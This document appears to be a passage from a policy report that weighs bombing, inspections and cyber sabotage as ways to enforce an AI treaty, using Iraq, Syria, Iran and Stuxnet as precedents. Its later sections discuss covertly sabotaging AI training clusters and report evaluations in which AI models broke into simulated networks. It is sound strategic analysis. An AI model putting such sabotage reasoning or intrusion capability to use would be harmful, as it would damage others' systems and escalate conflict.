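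true alarms: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

false alarms: 98 × 0.05 = 4.9

Of the 6.7 alarms, 1.8, or 27 per cent, are real. If the coalition bombed every site it flagged, nearly three out of four attacks would hit an innocent site, even though the test wrongly flags only 5 per cent of innocent sites.

How likely an alarm is to be right depends heavily on how common violations are. Suppose a test catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of compliant sites. If 50 of 100 sites were violators, it would produce 45 true alarms and 2.5 false ones, so an alarm would be right 95 per cent of the time. An analyst already convinced that a government is cheating will therefore read an ambiguous signal as near proof. Nobody knows the real proportion of violators among AI clusters, but there are many candidate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide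 above 10 megawatts, and tens of thousands of buildings might qualify if the threshold were 1 megawatt.

A second test of the same quality, applied to the 6.7 flagged sites, would leave about 1.6 violators and 0.25 innocent sites, so 87 per cent of the remaining alarms would be real. But this holds only if the two tests make independent mistakes. A thermal image and a photograph of the same cloud provider's data centre may both show that it is busy, and both would be misleading about its purpose.

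The coalition can tolerate many false alarms if an alarm leads only to a request for an explanation or an invitation to inspectors, but not if it leads to an air strike.

### Confident and wrong about Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged in a formal estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most also thought that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. On 5 February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the UN Security Council and assured it that solid sources supported every statement. He described mobile factories for biological weapons and showed satellite photographs of what he called chemical weapons bunkers. He also said that most American experts believed certain aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. The United States and its allies invaded the following month.

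The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States sent to find the weapons, reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles. In 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons, though Saddam Hussein hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. The tubes were for artillery rockets. Nearly all the intelligence on the mobile factories had come from an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball. American agencies circulated almost 100 reports based on his account, although German intelligence refused to let them question him directly. In 2011 he admitted that he had made the story up.

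The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that the intelligence didn't support most of the estimate's main judgements, and it blamed groupthink. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that analysts had started by assuming Iraq had the weapons, then accepted thin evidence in favour and explained away contrary evidence as Iraqi deception. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government's published dossier had left out warnings about the limits of the intelligence.

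The analysts' assumption had some basis. Before 1991 they had missed a large secret effort to enrich uranium in Iraq. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) counts this as one of four clear clandestine nuclear efforts uncovered since that year. The analysts were determined not to underestimate Iraq again. An intelligence agency that had just missed a hidden AI cluster would probably react the same way.

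The Silberman-Robb commission also found that analysts had noticed more activity at suspected chemical sites without realising that American satellites had begun photographing the sites more often. Some of the apparent increase came from the extra photographs. Analysts could easily repeat this mistake with data centres. A coalition that became suspicious of a non-party would watch it more closely, and would probably see more construction, deliveries and trucks even if activity there had not increased.

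Inspectors did better than the intelligence agencies. Iraq had readmitted them in November 2002 under threat of invasion, which suggests that threats can make a state grant access it doesn't owe. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme and that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said the remaining work would take months. The invasion began less than two weeks later, although Iraq would have needed years to build a nuclear bomb. A coalition facing a cluster that might finish a banned run in three days would find it much harder to wait for inspectors.

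## Has bombing stopped a weapons programme?

Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Since June 2025, Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear sites in two campaigns. Syria never rebuilt, as far as anyone knows, but Iraq began a larger programme in secret. Iran lost its three known working enrichment plants, but it probably still has enough uranium for about ten bombs, and inspectors can't say where it is.

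A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms in uranium fuel inside a reactor. Enrichment usually relies on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to raise the share of the rare isotope uranium-235 from 0.7 per cent to about 90 per cent. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, while the main targets in Iran were enrichment plants.

### Osirak, 1981

In 1975 France agreed to sell Iraq a 70-megawatt research reactor, later known as Osirak. France had refused to supply the type Iraq wanted, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. Iraq belonged to the NPT, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would visit every two to four weeks. French technicians would work at the reactor full-time and file daily reports. Israel was still alarmed, with some reason, because Saddam Hussein had publicly called the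 purchase a first step towards an Arab atomic weapon. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor before it had run.

In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter argues that the reactor was a poor way to make a bomb and collects several estimates of how much plutonium it could have produced. The last column of the table shows how long the reactor would have taken to produce 5 kilograms at each estimated rate. Reiter gives 5 kilograms as the minimum for the most sophisticated bomb design, and Iraq would probably have needed more.

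| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |
| Jeremy Tamsett, a defender of the raid | 25 kg | 10 weeks |

Tamsett's figure is three times Israel's own estimate and looks far too high. But by the French or Israeli estimate, Iraq could have had enough plutonium for a bomb in little more than a year if nobody had noticed.

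Reiter thinks somebody would have noticed Iraq diverting plutonium. Diverting enough for one bomb would have taken about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool. It would also have used extra fuel, which France supplied and could have withheld. Critics of the inspections, including the former IAEA official Roger Richter, worried among other things that Iraq could shut the inspectors out. Iraq had done so for a few months in 1980, claiming that an Iranian air raid had left the building unsafe. However, some French technicians stayed, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. Reiter's argument seems strong for as long as the technicians remained. Iraq had agreed to admit them only until 1989, and after that detection would have depended more on the IAEA and on French control of the fuel.

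Three months after the raid on Osirak, Saddam brought back the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had been in detention since 1979, and eventually put him in charge of the nuclear programme. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the NPT so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was in ruins, while secretly working on enrichment elsewhere. By August 1990 it had one working centrifuge and plans for 1,000, which Jafar expected to be ready by 1993 or 1994. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year by 1997.

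It is unclear whether Iraq had a weapons programme for Israel to interrupt. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), concludes from new Iraqi sources that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. She thinks Iraq wanted the reactor mainly to learn skills it could later use in a better reactor hidden from inspectors. Reiter believes that in December 1979 Saddam had already ordered his scientists to build a bomb. But his source is the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whom Saddam's son-in-law called a professional liar. Braut-Hegghammer's account therefore seems somewhat more reliable on this point, though in both accounts Saddam wanted the option of a bomb.

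There is still a respectable case that the Osirak raid worked, since Iraq had no bomb in 1991. Tamsett argues that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to enrichment, where it ran into severe supply and engineering problems. Charles Duelfer, the CIA's chief weapons investigator in Iraq, also found that the loss drove Iraq to secret enrichment (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). France declined to rebuild the reactor, although Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argues that the raid delayed Iraq until the Gulf War, which was as long as the delay needed to last.

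Reiter replies that Iraq would have had no working bomb by 1991 even with enough plutonium, because its scientists had not solved basic problems of bomb design. Pollack's argument also depends on Saddam invading Kuwait in 1990 and losing the war that followed, which Israel could not have planned for in 1981. Had Saddam waited a few years, he might have had several bombs despite the delay, from a programme that nobody outside Iraq was watching. According to Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, the political scientist Scott Silverstone uses Osirak as an example of what he calls the preventive war paradox, in which a well-executed attack leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

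### Al Kibar, 2007

Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al Kibar, in eastern Syria, on 6 September 2007. In April 2008 American intelligence officials showed photographs taken inside the building during construction. They said it had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and similar to the one that makes plutonium for North Korea's bombs. Syria had never declared the reactor, so no inspector had been there.

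President George W. Bush had turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian site. American agencies were confident that the building was a reactor, but they had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Israel thought the evidence of a reactor was enough. A coalition could easily have similarly good evidence that a cluster exists but poor evidence of what it is for.

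Israel then kept quiet, hoping that Bashar al-Assad would not feel obliged to retaliate for an attack nobody had publicly claimed. He did not retaliate. Syria said the target was an unused military building, cleared away the ruins and built over the site. Few governments protested. The IAEA visited once, in June 2008, and found traces of uranium. In 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor. Israel did not officially admit the attack until March 2018.

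Nobody has found any sign that Syria tried to rebuild the reactor. This may be because the whole project depended on North Korea, whose role was now public, and because Syria had denied having a reactor and could hardly build a replacement openly. Civil war broke out in 2011, and the Islamic State later held the area, but by the time the war began Syria had already gone more than three years without a known attempt. In September 2025, after Assad's fall, the IAEA reported finding uranium particles at another Syrian site that it had linked to al Kibar. The project was therefore probably larger than one building, but the particles are not evidence that Syria revived it.

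In a 2011 Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer offers a hypothesis to explain cases like this. A state with only the beginnings of a programme may find rebuilding too expensive and struggle to find anyone to sell it the technology. A state that has nearly mastered the technology can rebuild faster, has more invested in the programme, and has more powerful people whose careers depend on it. The hypothesis fits Syria well but Iraq less well, since Iraq was also at an early stage in 1981 and then multiplied its effort. But Iraq had oil money, trained scientists and European companies willing to sell it equipment.

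### Iran since June 2025

Iran's programme was far more advanced. It had three working enrichment plants, and the IAEA could visit all its declared sites. Before the war Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further, according to *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026). Reaching 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material. The IAEA said it had no credible sign of a coordinated programme to build a weapon.

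Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear sites and killing more than ten nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 22 June, using its largest bunker-busting bombs on the underground plant at Fordo and also striking Natanz and Isfahan. The fighting stopped two days later. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and American and Israeli forces struck nuclear sites again. That war had not ended by late November.

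Estimates of the damage have varied from the start.

| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 21 June 2025 | President Trump | Sites "completely and totally obliterated" |
| 24 June 2025 | US Defense Intelligence Agency, in a leaked early report | Programme set back by months |
| 25 June 2025 | CIA Director John Ratcliffe | Severe damage; key sites would take years to rebuild |
| 29 June 2025 | IAEA chief Rafael Grossi | Iran could be enriching again within months |
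| 2 July 2025 | US Defense Department | Programme set back by one to two years |
| November 2025 | White House National Security Strategy | Programme "significantly degraded" |
| August 2026 | Ellie Geranmayeh, European Council on Foreign Relations | Capability largely still there |

Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) relayed Geranmayeh's judgement from an interview. Some of these assessments are compatible because they measure different things. A destroyed factory can take years to replace, while its owner needs only months to set up a small workshop elsewhere. The stockpile matters more than the damage to the plants, because the remaining 1 per cent of the enrichment work would not take a large plant.

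The bombing probably didn't destroy Iran's uranium stockpile. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that 265 to 287 kilograms may be buried at Isfahan and up to 80 at Fordo, with the rest at Natanz, which would then hold at least 74 kilograms. Ynet reports that most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, and American agencies reportedly believe Iran can still reach the Isfahan material through a narrow opening.

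Nobody outside Iran can check whether bombing stopped its nuclear programme, because the attacks ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff by the end of June 2025 for their safety, and Iran has not let them return to the bombed sites. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, expected inspectors to return under an interim memorandum between Washington and Tehran. By November they had visited only the Bushehr power station. *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the IAEA could not establish the size, composition or location of Iran's uranium stockpile in its quarterly report of 1 September 2026. That month the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council.

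On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that morning. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). If Israel had waited a week, inspectors might at least have learned the plant's location.

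Iran says that inspections can't resume while Trump keeps threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. It also worries about where the inspectors' information would go. In early November the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the programme (Scripps News' *US offers millions for information on Iran’s nuclear program* (2026)). Iran then pressed the IAEA to keep its findings confidential, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Confidentiality is convenient for a government that may have something to hide, but where the findings go is a real problem for any inspectorate, because a list of what survived one bombing campaign would be useful for planning another.

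Both sides have since repeated their positions. On 19 November Britain, France, Germany and the United States said that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning. Iran's deputy foreign minister had earlier said that inspectors would have no access until the war was permanently over. Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026) gives both statements.

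Iran also began building a new underground complex in December 2025, six months after the first strikes. Satellite images show it about halfway between Isfahan and a fortified mountain site near Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security finds the pace of work unusual. The complex may be for missiles, though the institute can't rule out a nuclear use (The Times of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026)). Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 29 November that Iran had built its underground nuclear sites because of the threat of attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Fordo was underground long before 2025, so the threat alone may have caused some of this building.

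Before the war, Iran could have enriched enough material for a first weapon within weeks. It now has no known working enrichment plant, and it had not tested a bomb by the end of November 2026. But Iran had held back from building a weapon for years before anyone attacked, so the absence of a bomb is weak evidence that the attacks prevented one. The attackers don't seem to regard the job as done. They resumed bombing after eight months. In October Vice-President JD Vance was still demanding a "meaningful" cut in Iran's enrichment capacity, and in November the two governments were reportedly discussing another offensive (JNS's *Trump wants ‘real deal’ with Tehran that is ‘acceptable to me’* (2026)).

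In the 2011 brief, Braut-Hegghammer warned that attacking a state like Iran, which could make bomb material but whose leaders hadn't agreed to build a bomb, might speed up its progress to a weapon. Nobody can yet tell if she was right, because Iran's leaders would keep a decision to build a bomb secret, and the inspectors best placed to notice the work have had no access to the enrichment sites since June 2025.

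The coalition would have no inspectors to lose in a state that had never joined an AI treaty, just as there were none at al Kibar in Syria. But a state that was leaving the treaty might still be admitting inspectors during its 12 months' notice, and an attack in that period would probably end their access.

### Which programmes get bombed

Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2009), built a data set of every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. In their statistical tests, three circumstances stood out as making an attack, or serious thought of one, more likely: the two states had fought before, the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and the two governments had very different foreign policy interests. They found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation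 held attackers back.

In a second study, Fuhrmann and Kreps examined whether the attacks worked. Their summary of both studies, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), reports that some attacks did hinder the target's ability to build a bomb. Most took place during wars already under way, including the Second World War, the Iran–Iraq War and the Gulf War of 1991. The only two peacetime strikes were Osirak and al Kibar. Israel could succeed against both because Iraq and Syria had each put their important facilities in one place. Attacks also sometimes scared off foreign suppliers, as when France stopped helping Iraq.

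Fuhrmann and Kreps doubted that any of this would apply to Iran, whose programme had many sites, some possibly secret, and whose own experts could rebuild it. They also thought an attack less likely than the news suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. That reason was out of date by June 2025, since the two countries had fired missiles at each other in 2024. The attackers also achieved more militarily than Fuhrmann and Kreps had implied, reaching all three known enrichment plants. The missing plant at Isfahan supports their worry about secret sites.

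Two peacetime strikes are too few to estimate a success rate. If Syria counts as a success and Iraq as a failure, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of success runs from about 1 per cent to 99 per cent. Adding Iran would hardly narrow the interval, and people disagree on how to count it. There are more wartime cases, but it is hard to separate the effect of the bombing from that of the invasion, blockade or defeat of the government that came with it.

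The attackers also chose their targets, so the record isn't a fair sample. Governments are more likely to bomb a programme if they think they can stop it. Suppose that 20 countries have forbidden programmes. Five keep everything at one known site, where bombing works 80 per cent of the time, and 15 have scattered and hidden their work, so that bombing works 10 per cent of the time. If attackers only ever bomb the five easy targets, the record will show an 80 per cent success rate. A government that relied on this record and bombed all 20 would stop

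5 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.1 = 5.5

programmes, or about 28 per cent. The numbers are invented, but governments do decline hard targets. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and left it alone, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

A second bias works in the opposite direction. If states attack the enemies that frighten them most, as Fuhrmann and Kreps find, they may be attacking the governments most determined to continue their programmes. Bombing would then look less effective than it would be against an average government. There is no good way to tell which bias is larger, but the easy-target bias matters more for a treaty, because a coalition that promised to act against every large unregistered cluster could no longer leave the hard ones alone. Article XII of the MIRI drafts permits force without requiring it, so members could still legally decline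 to act, but doing so often would weaken the deterrent.

### Iraq with inspectors and without

Iraq in the 1990s allows a rough comparison between bombing followed by inspections and bombing alone. When the Gulf War air campaign began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. After the war, inspectors found more than 20. Fuhrmann and Kreps give this kind of ignorance as one reason the campaign had limited success against the nuclear programme.

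The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under supervision. The IAEA oversaw the nuclear work, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest. Iraq could not freely export oil until both bodies were satisfied. Iraq broke the terms early and repeatedly. In June 1991 inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying secret enrichment equipment away from a site, while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

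The inspectors made progress anyway. In 1992 they had Iraq's main bomb-design centre, Al Atheer, blown up after it had come through the war largely intact. By February 1994 they had removed all the weapons-usable uranium and plutonium they knew of. UNSCOM oversaw the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. Its questions about imports of bacterial growth medium forced Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had produced biological warfare agents. Iraq did not admit putting them into weapons until Saddam's son-in-law defected the next month. Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, credits the combination of the 1991 bombing and the inspections with curtailing Iraq's enrichment work.

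Inspection in Iraq depended on force. The government let inspectors in because it had just lost a war, and it kept admitting them under sanctions and the threat of more bombing. Few coalitions would have that much power over a state outside the treaty that had an unregistered cluster. But the inspectors found most of what the bombing had missed and, unlike pilots, could confirm that a site was out of operation.

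At the end of October 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM. The inspectors left on 16 December, and that night the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, four days of air strikes on about 100 targets. Fuhrmann counts only one nuclear-related plant among them. American commanders estimated that the strikes had set back Iraq's missile programme by one to two years.

Desert Fox may have achieved more than people thought at the time. David Kay, the first head of the Iraq Survey Group, later said that the strikes had demoralised Iraqi weapons officials and that their programmes never regained momentum. That is a serious point in favour of the strikes, though Iraq had already ended its nuclear programme and had almost no banned weapons left when they began.

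The strikes ended the UN weapons inspections, which had already been failing. Inspectors did not return for nearly four years, so nobody could check on the ground whether Iraq had restarted any weapons programme. Between January 2000 and September 2001, while the inspectors were away, American agencies circulated reports of mobile germ factories invented by an Iraqi defector known as Curveball.

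## What did Stuxnet achieve?

More than fifteen years before they bombed Natanz, the United States and Israel tried to break the centrifuges there with software that security researchers named Stuxnet. It is the best-documented case of a state secretly wrecking another state's nuclear machinery through its computers, and the obvious precedent for the covert step on the MAIM ladder, between spying and open attack. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, but Iran made more enriched uranium each month while they were being destroyed than it had before.

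### Normal readings from failing machines

Iran's IR-1 centrifuges at Natanz are thin rotors that spin extremely fast and often break. Small industrial computers control their speed and the flow of uranium gas through linked groups of centrifuges, called cascades. Those computers had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried Stuxnet into the plant, knowingly or not.

Stuxnet did nothing until it detected the particular equipment at Natanz. It then occasionally pushed the centrifuges outside their safe limits while showing the control room normal readings. The staff saw centrifuges fail at an unusual rate but had no obvious reason to suspect the computers.

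An early version of Stuxnet was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It interfered with only six of the 18 cascades in Iran's first large group of centrifuges. The institute doesn't know why, but notes that an attack on this scale could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

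### How much Iran lost

The Christian Science Monitor reported that international inspectors counted a peak of 8,692 installed centrifuges at Natanz in November 2009, and that Iran had taken about 1,000 out of use by February 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) inferred in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that these machines had broken, and that the losses exceeded even the IR-1's usual failure rate. Iran never published its own count, but its nuclear chief, Ali Akbar Salehi, said that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*.

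The IAEA's quarterly reports allow a rough check of Stuxnet's effect on enrichment. The table gives amounts of low-enriched uranium as the weight of the gas the centrifuges process. The centrifuge counts come from inspections within a few weeks of each date.

| Date | Centrifuges enriching | Uranium enriched so far | Monthly average since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of May 2009 | 4,920 | 1,339 kg | |
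| End of October 2009 | 3,936 | 1,763 kg | 85 kg |
| End of January 2010 | 3,772 | 2,065 kg | 101 kg |
| Early August 2010 | 3,772 | 2,803 kg | 119 kg |
| Early February 2011 | 5,184 | 3,606 kg | 133 kg |

Between May 2009 and January 2010 the number of working centrifuges fell by almost a quarter, but Iran's monthly output of enriched uranium rose because each centrifuge produced more. Enrichment stopped completely for a few days in November 2010. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, asked whether Stuxnet was responsible for the stoppage, but nobody has established the cause.

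Iran might have made still more without the attack. In the first half of 2010, 1,000 extra machines working as well as the others would have added

119 kg ÷ 3,772 × 1,000 ≈ 32 kg a month

Over a year that comes to about 380 kilograms, or roughly three months' output. The true loss could be smaller, since more than half of the installed centrifuges weren't enriching anyway, or larger if Stuxnet was the reason some of them were idle.

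Early estimates of the delay were much longer. Ralph Langner, a German engineer who helped decode Stuxnet, said in December 2010 that it had set Iran back two years. American officials later claimed 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in a student journal. But Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), as quoted by the Cato Institute, says that Stuxnet at best caused "only a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

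Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Iran did not get back above its May 2009 number of working centrifuges until early 2011, about 20 months later. Counting centrifuges can therefore give a delay close to the officials' figure, though ordinary breakdowns probably account for some of it. The delay is a few months at most when measured in uranium, which matters more to a government worried about a bomb.

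A 2011 report by the Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in the Iran Times, says Stuxnet slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of enriched uranium. It adds that Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges. Iran had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to routine failures, which would have left enough for 2,000 to 5,000 more. Losing another 1,000 to Stuxnet would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve.

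Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, goes furthest. She calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and thinks the attack may even have helped Iran on balance. Her best argument is that Iran wasn't making weapons-grade uranium in 2009, so a short interruption gained its opponents little. Firstpost quotes her as saying that the same attack during a rush for a bomb "could have bought concerned nations valuable time". A coalition would face that sort of rush if a non-party began a banned training run.

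Stuxnet had two advantages over the later bombing that these numbers don't measure. It killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and Iran did not expel the inspectors, which is why the figures in the table exist. But it did not end Iran's centrifuge program. An explosion in July 2020 destroyed about three-fourths of a new centrifuge assembly plant at Natanz, and another blast and a blackout damaged centrifuges there the following April, according to Zero Day's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Lindsay now sees Stuxnet less as a single act of cyber warfare than as part of two decades of connected covert campaigns, according to a talk summary published by the Hertie School.

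### What it cost the attackers

The code spread beyond Natanz. A Belarusian antivirus firm found it in June 2010, and by September the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, most of them in Iran but others in many countries. The code did little harm outside Natanz because it acted only on equipment like that used there. Researchers published their analyses of it, so Iran learned why its centrifuges had been breaking, and every other government could study the design.

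The identity of Stuxnet's makers stayed secret for about two years longer, until The New York Times reported in June 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built it under the code name Olympic Games. Neither government has formally admitted this, but hardly anyone doubts it now.

Two large Iranian cyberattacks followed. In August 2012 a program called Shamoon erased data on about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. From September, floods of junk traffic repeatedly knocked the websites of American banks offline. American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over the bank attacks in 2016. The best evidence of a motive is a National Security Agency document from April 2013, which The Intercept later published. It said intercepted communications showed the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector.

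Iran had grievances besides Stuxnet. In 2012 the United States and Europe imposed heavy sanctions on its banks and oil exports, and that April an unidentified attacker erased data at its oil ministry. Shamoon looks more like a copy of the oil ministry attack than a reply to the damage at Natanz. Stuxnet very probably contributed to Iran's decision to build up its cyber forces, but the later attacks might have happened without it.

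### From centrifuges to training runs

Some of what made Stuxnet work would also help someone sabotage an AI project. A large cluster, like a hall of IR-1 centrifuges, fails often enough on its own to hide deliberate damage. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. A few more would not have pointed to a foreign government, and this deniability might spare the attacker retaliation.

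Errors in calculations would be harder to spot than broken hardware. The nearest known precedent for causing such errors is Fast16, a program older than Stuxnet. According to Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026), it silently altered the results of high-precision calculations and physical simulations, was probably American and was aimed at Iran. SecurityWeek reports that it may have targeted three simulation programs, one of which Iran may have used for nuclear weapons research. Nobody has shown that Fast16 corrupted an Iranian result.

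A developer who found such an error might have to recheck months of earlier work, and could lose more time to the checking than to the error itself. But AI companies test their models constantly, so an error big enough to ruin a model would probably show up in the test scores. An error too small to be noticed might not slow the project much. Covertly corrupting a powerful model could also make it behave unpredictably, which makes it an odd choice for a coalition that mainly fears unpredictable AI.

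The physical damage at Natanz has no close parallel in a cluster. Stuxnet could break centrifuge rotors through software because they were already spinning near their limits. Chips have no such moving parts, and engineers can usually repair corrupted software by wiping the machines and reinstalling it. The saboteurs could also work slowly, breaking a few centrifuges at a time, because Iran needed years to build up its stock of enriched uranium, whereas a large cluster can cross the draft treaty's threshold for banned training within days.

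A non-party cut off from the chip trade couldn't easily replace lost processors, so it might face a shortage like Iran's shortage of spare parts. That helps the coalition only if the sabotage destroys chips.

### Years of work before the first failure

The operation took a long time to prepare. The New York Times dates its start to around 2006, about three years before the heaviest known losses. Engineers reportedly rehearsed on centrifuges of the same family, including some that Libya had handed over when it gave up its nuclear programme. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited someone to get the code into the plant. The designers also knew the layout of the cascades in detail.

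Lindsay concludes that this complexity makes cyberattacks harder than people had assumed, and that such attacks mainly add a little to the power strong states already have over weak ones. A coalition led by the United States and China would have the money and the experts, but it would be short of time if it found the cluster only after the chips were running. If it noticed the building at the start of construction, it might have 18 to 30 months, enough for serious preparation but less time than Stuxnet took.

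A cluster may be easier to prepare for in one respect: many clusters use the same Nvidia chips and much of the same software, so the coalition could practise on identical machines at home. It would know less about clusters in a country that made its own chips. Either way, it would need access to the site, and would probably have to break into foreign networks before it knew whether their owners were doing anything wrong. If the owners found the intruders, they could reasonably conclude that an attack was coming.

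Crude disruption takes less preparation than hidden damage. Shamoon erased 30,000 Aramco computers within hours, and the company needed more than a week to restore its main internal network. A coalition with only weeks to act could realistically attempt something similar, and the victim would know at once that somebody had attacked it.

AI could shorten the preparation for an attack like Stuxnet, but it would also help defenders. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model had taken over a small, weakly defended simulated company network in three of ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December these two newer models had broken into a much better protected network in every completed run, although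 its designers had planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a set-up error gave the models more access than AISI had intended. The models also only had to gain control of the network, which is much easier than damaging it unnoticed for months. AISI staff also spent two weeks using frontier models to search their own research platform for flaws, and fixed several, including one that let an intruder impersonate other users. A state outside the treaty could soon do the same, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimates that freely downloadable models are only four to six months behind the best ones, according to Enter.co's *Ciberataques con inteligencia artificial*. Sabotage will probably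 become easier against governments that neglect their security, but a state building a secret cluster has good reason to search it for flaws first.

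## What would disabling a data centre achieve?

Destroying a data centre can deprive a developer of its chips, but the developer will usually still have its staff, methods and copies of its models. The time the coalition gains therefore depends on how soon the non-party can get more chips, and on how far better algorithms reduce the number it needs. Until 2026 there was almost no evidence from real attacks. That year Iran hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf and Ukraine hit facilities belonging to the Russian company Yandex, but nobody has shown that either campaign delayed a frontier AI project.

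### Reactors, centrifuges and server halls

| | Reactor | Enrichment plant | Large AI data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Gives off heat, up to 70 MW at Osirak | A few hundred kilowatts for one bomb's worth a year | About 10 MW for 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Time to build | Osirak was unfinished after more than five years | Four to five years at Fordo | 18 to 30 months |
| Civilian use | Research, medical isotopes, electricity | Reactor fuel | Anything from banking to food delivery |
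| What survives its loss | Scientists and designs | Scientists, spare parts, uranium stored elsewhere | Staff, algorithms, copied models, sometimes the chips |

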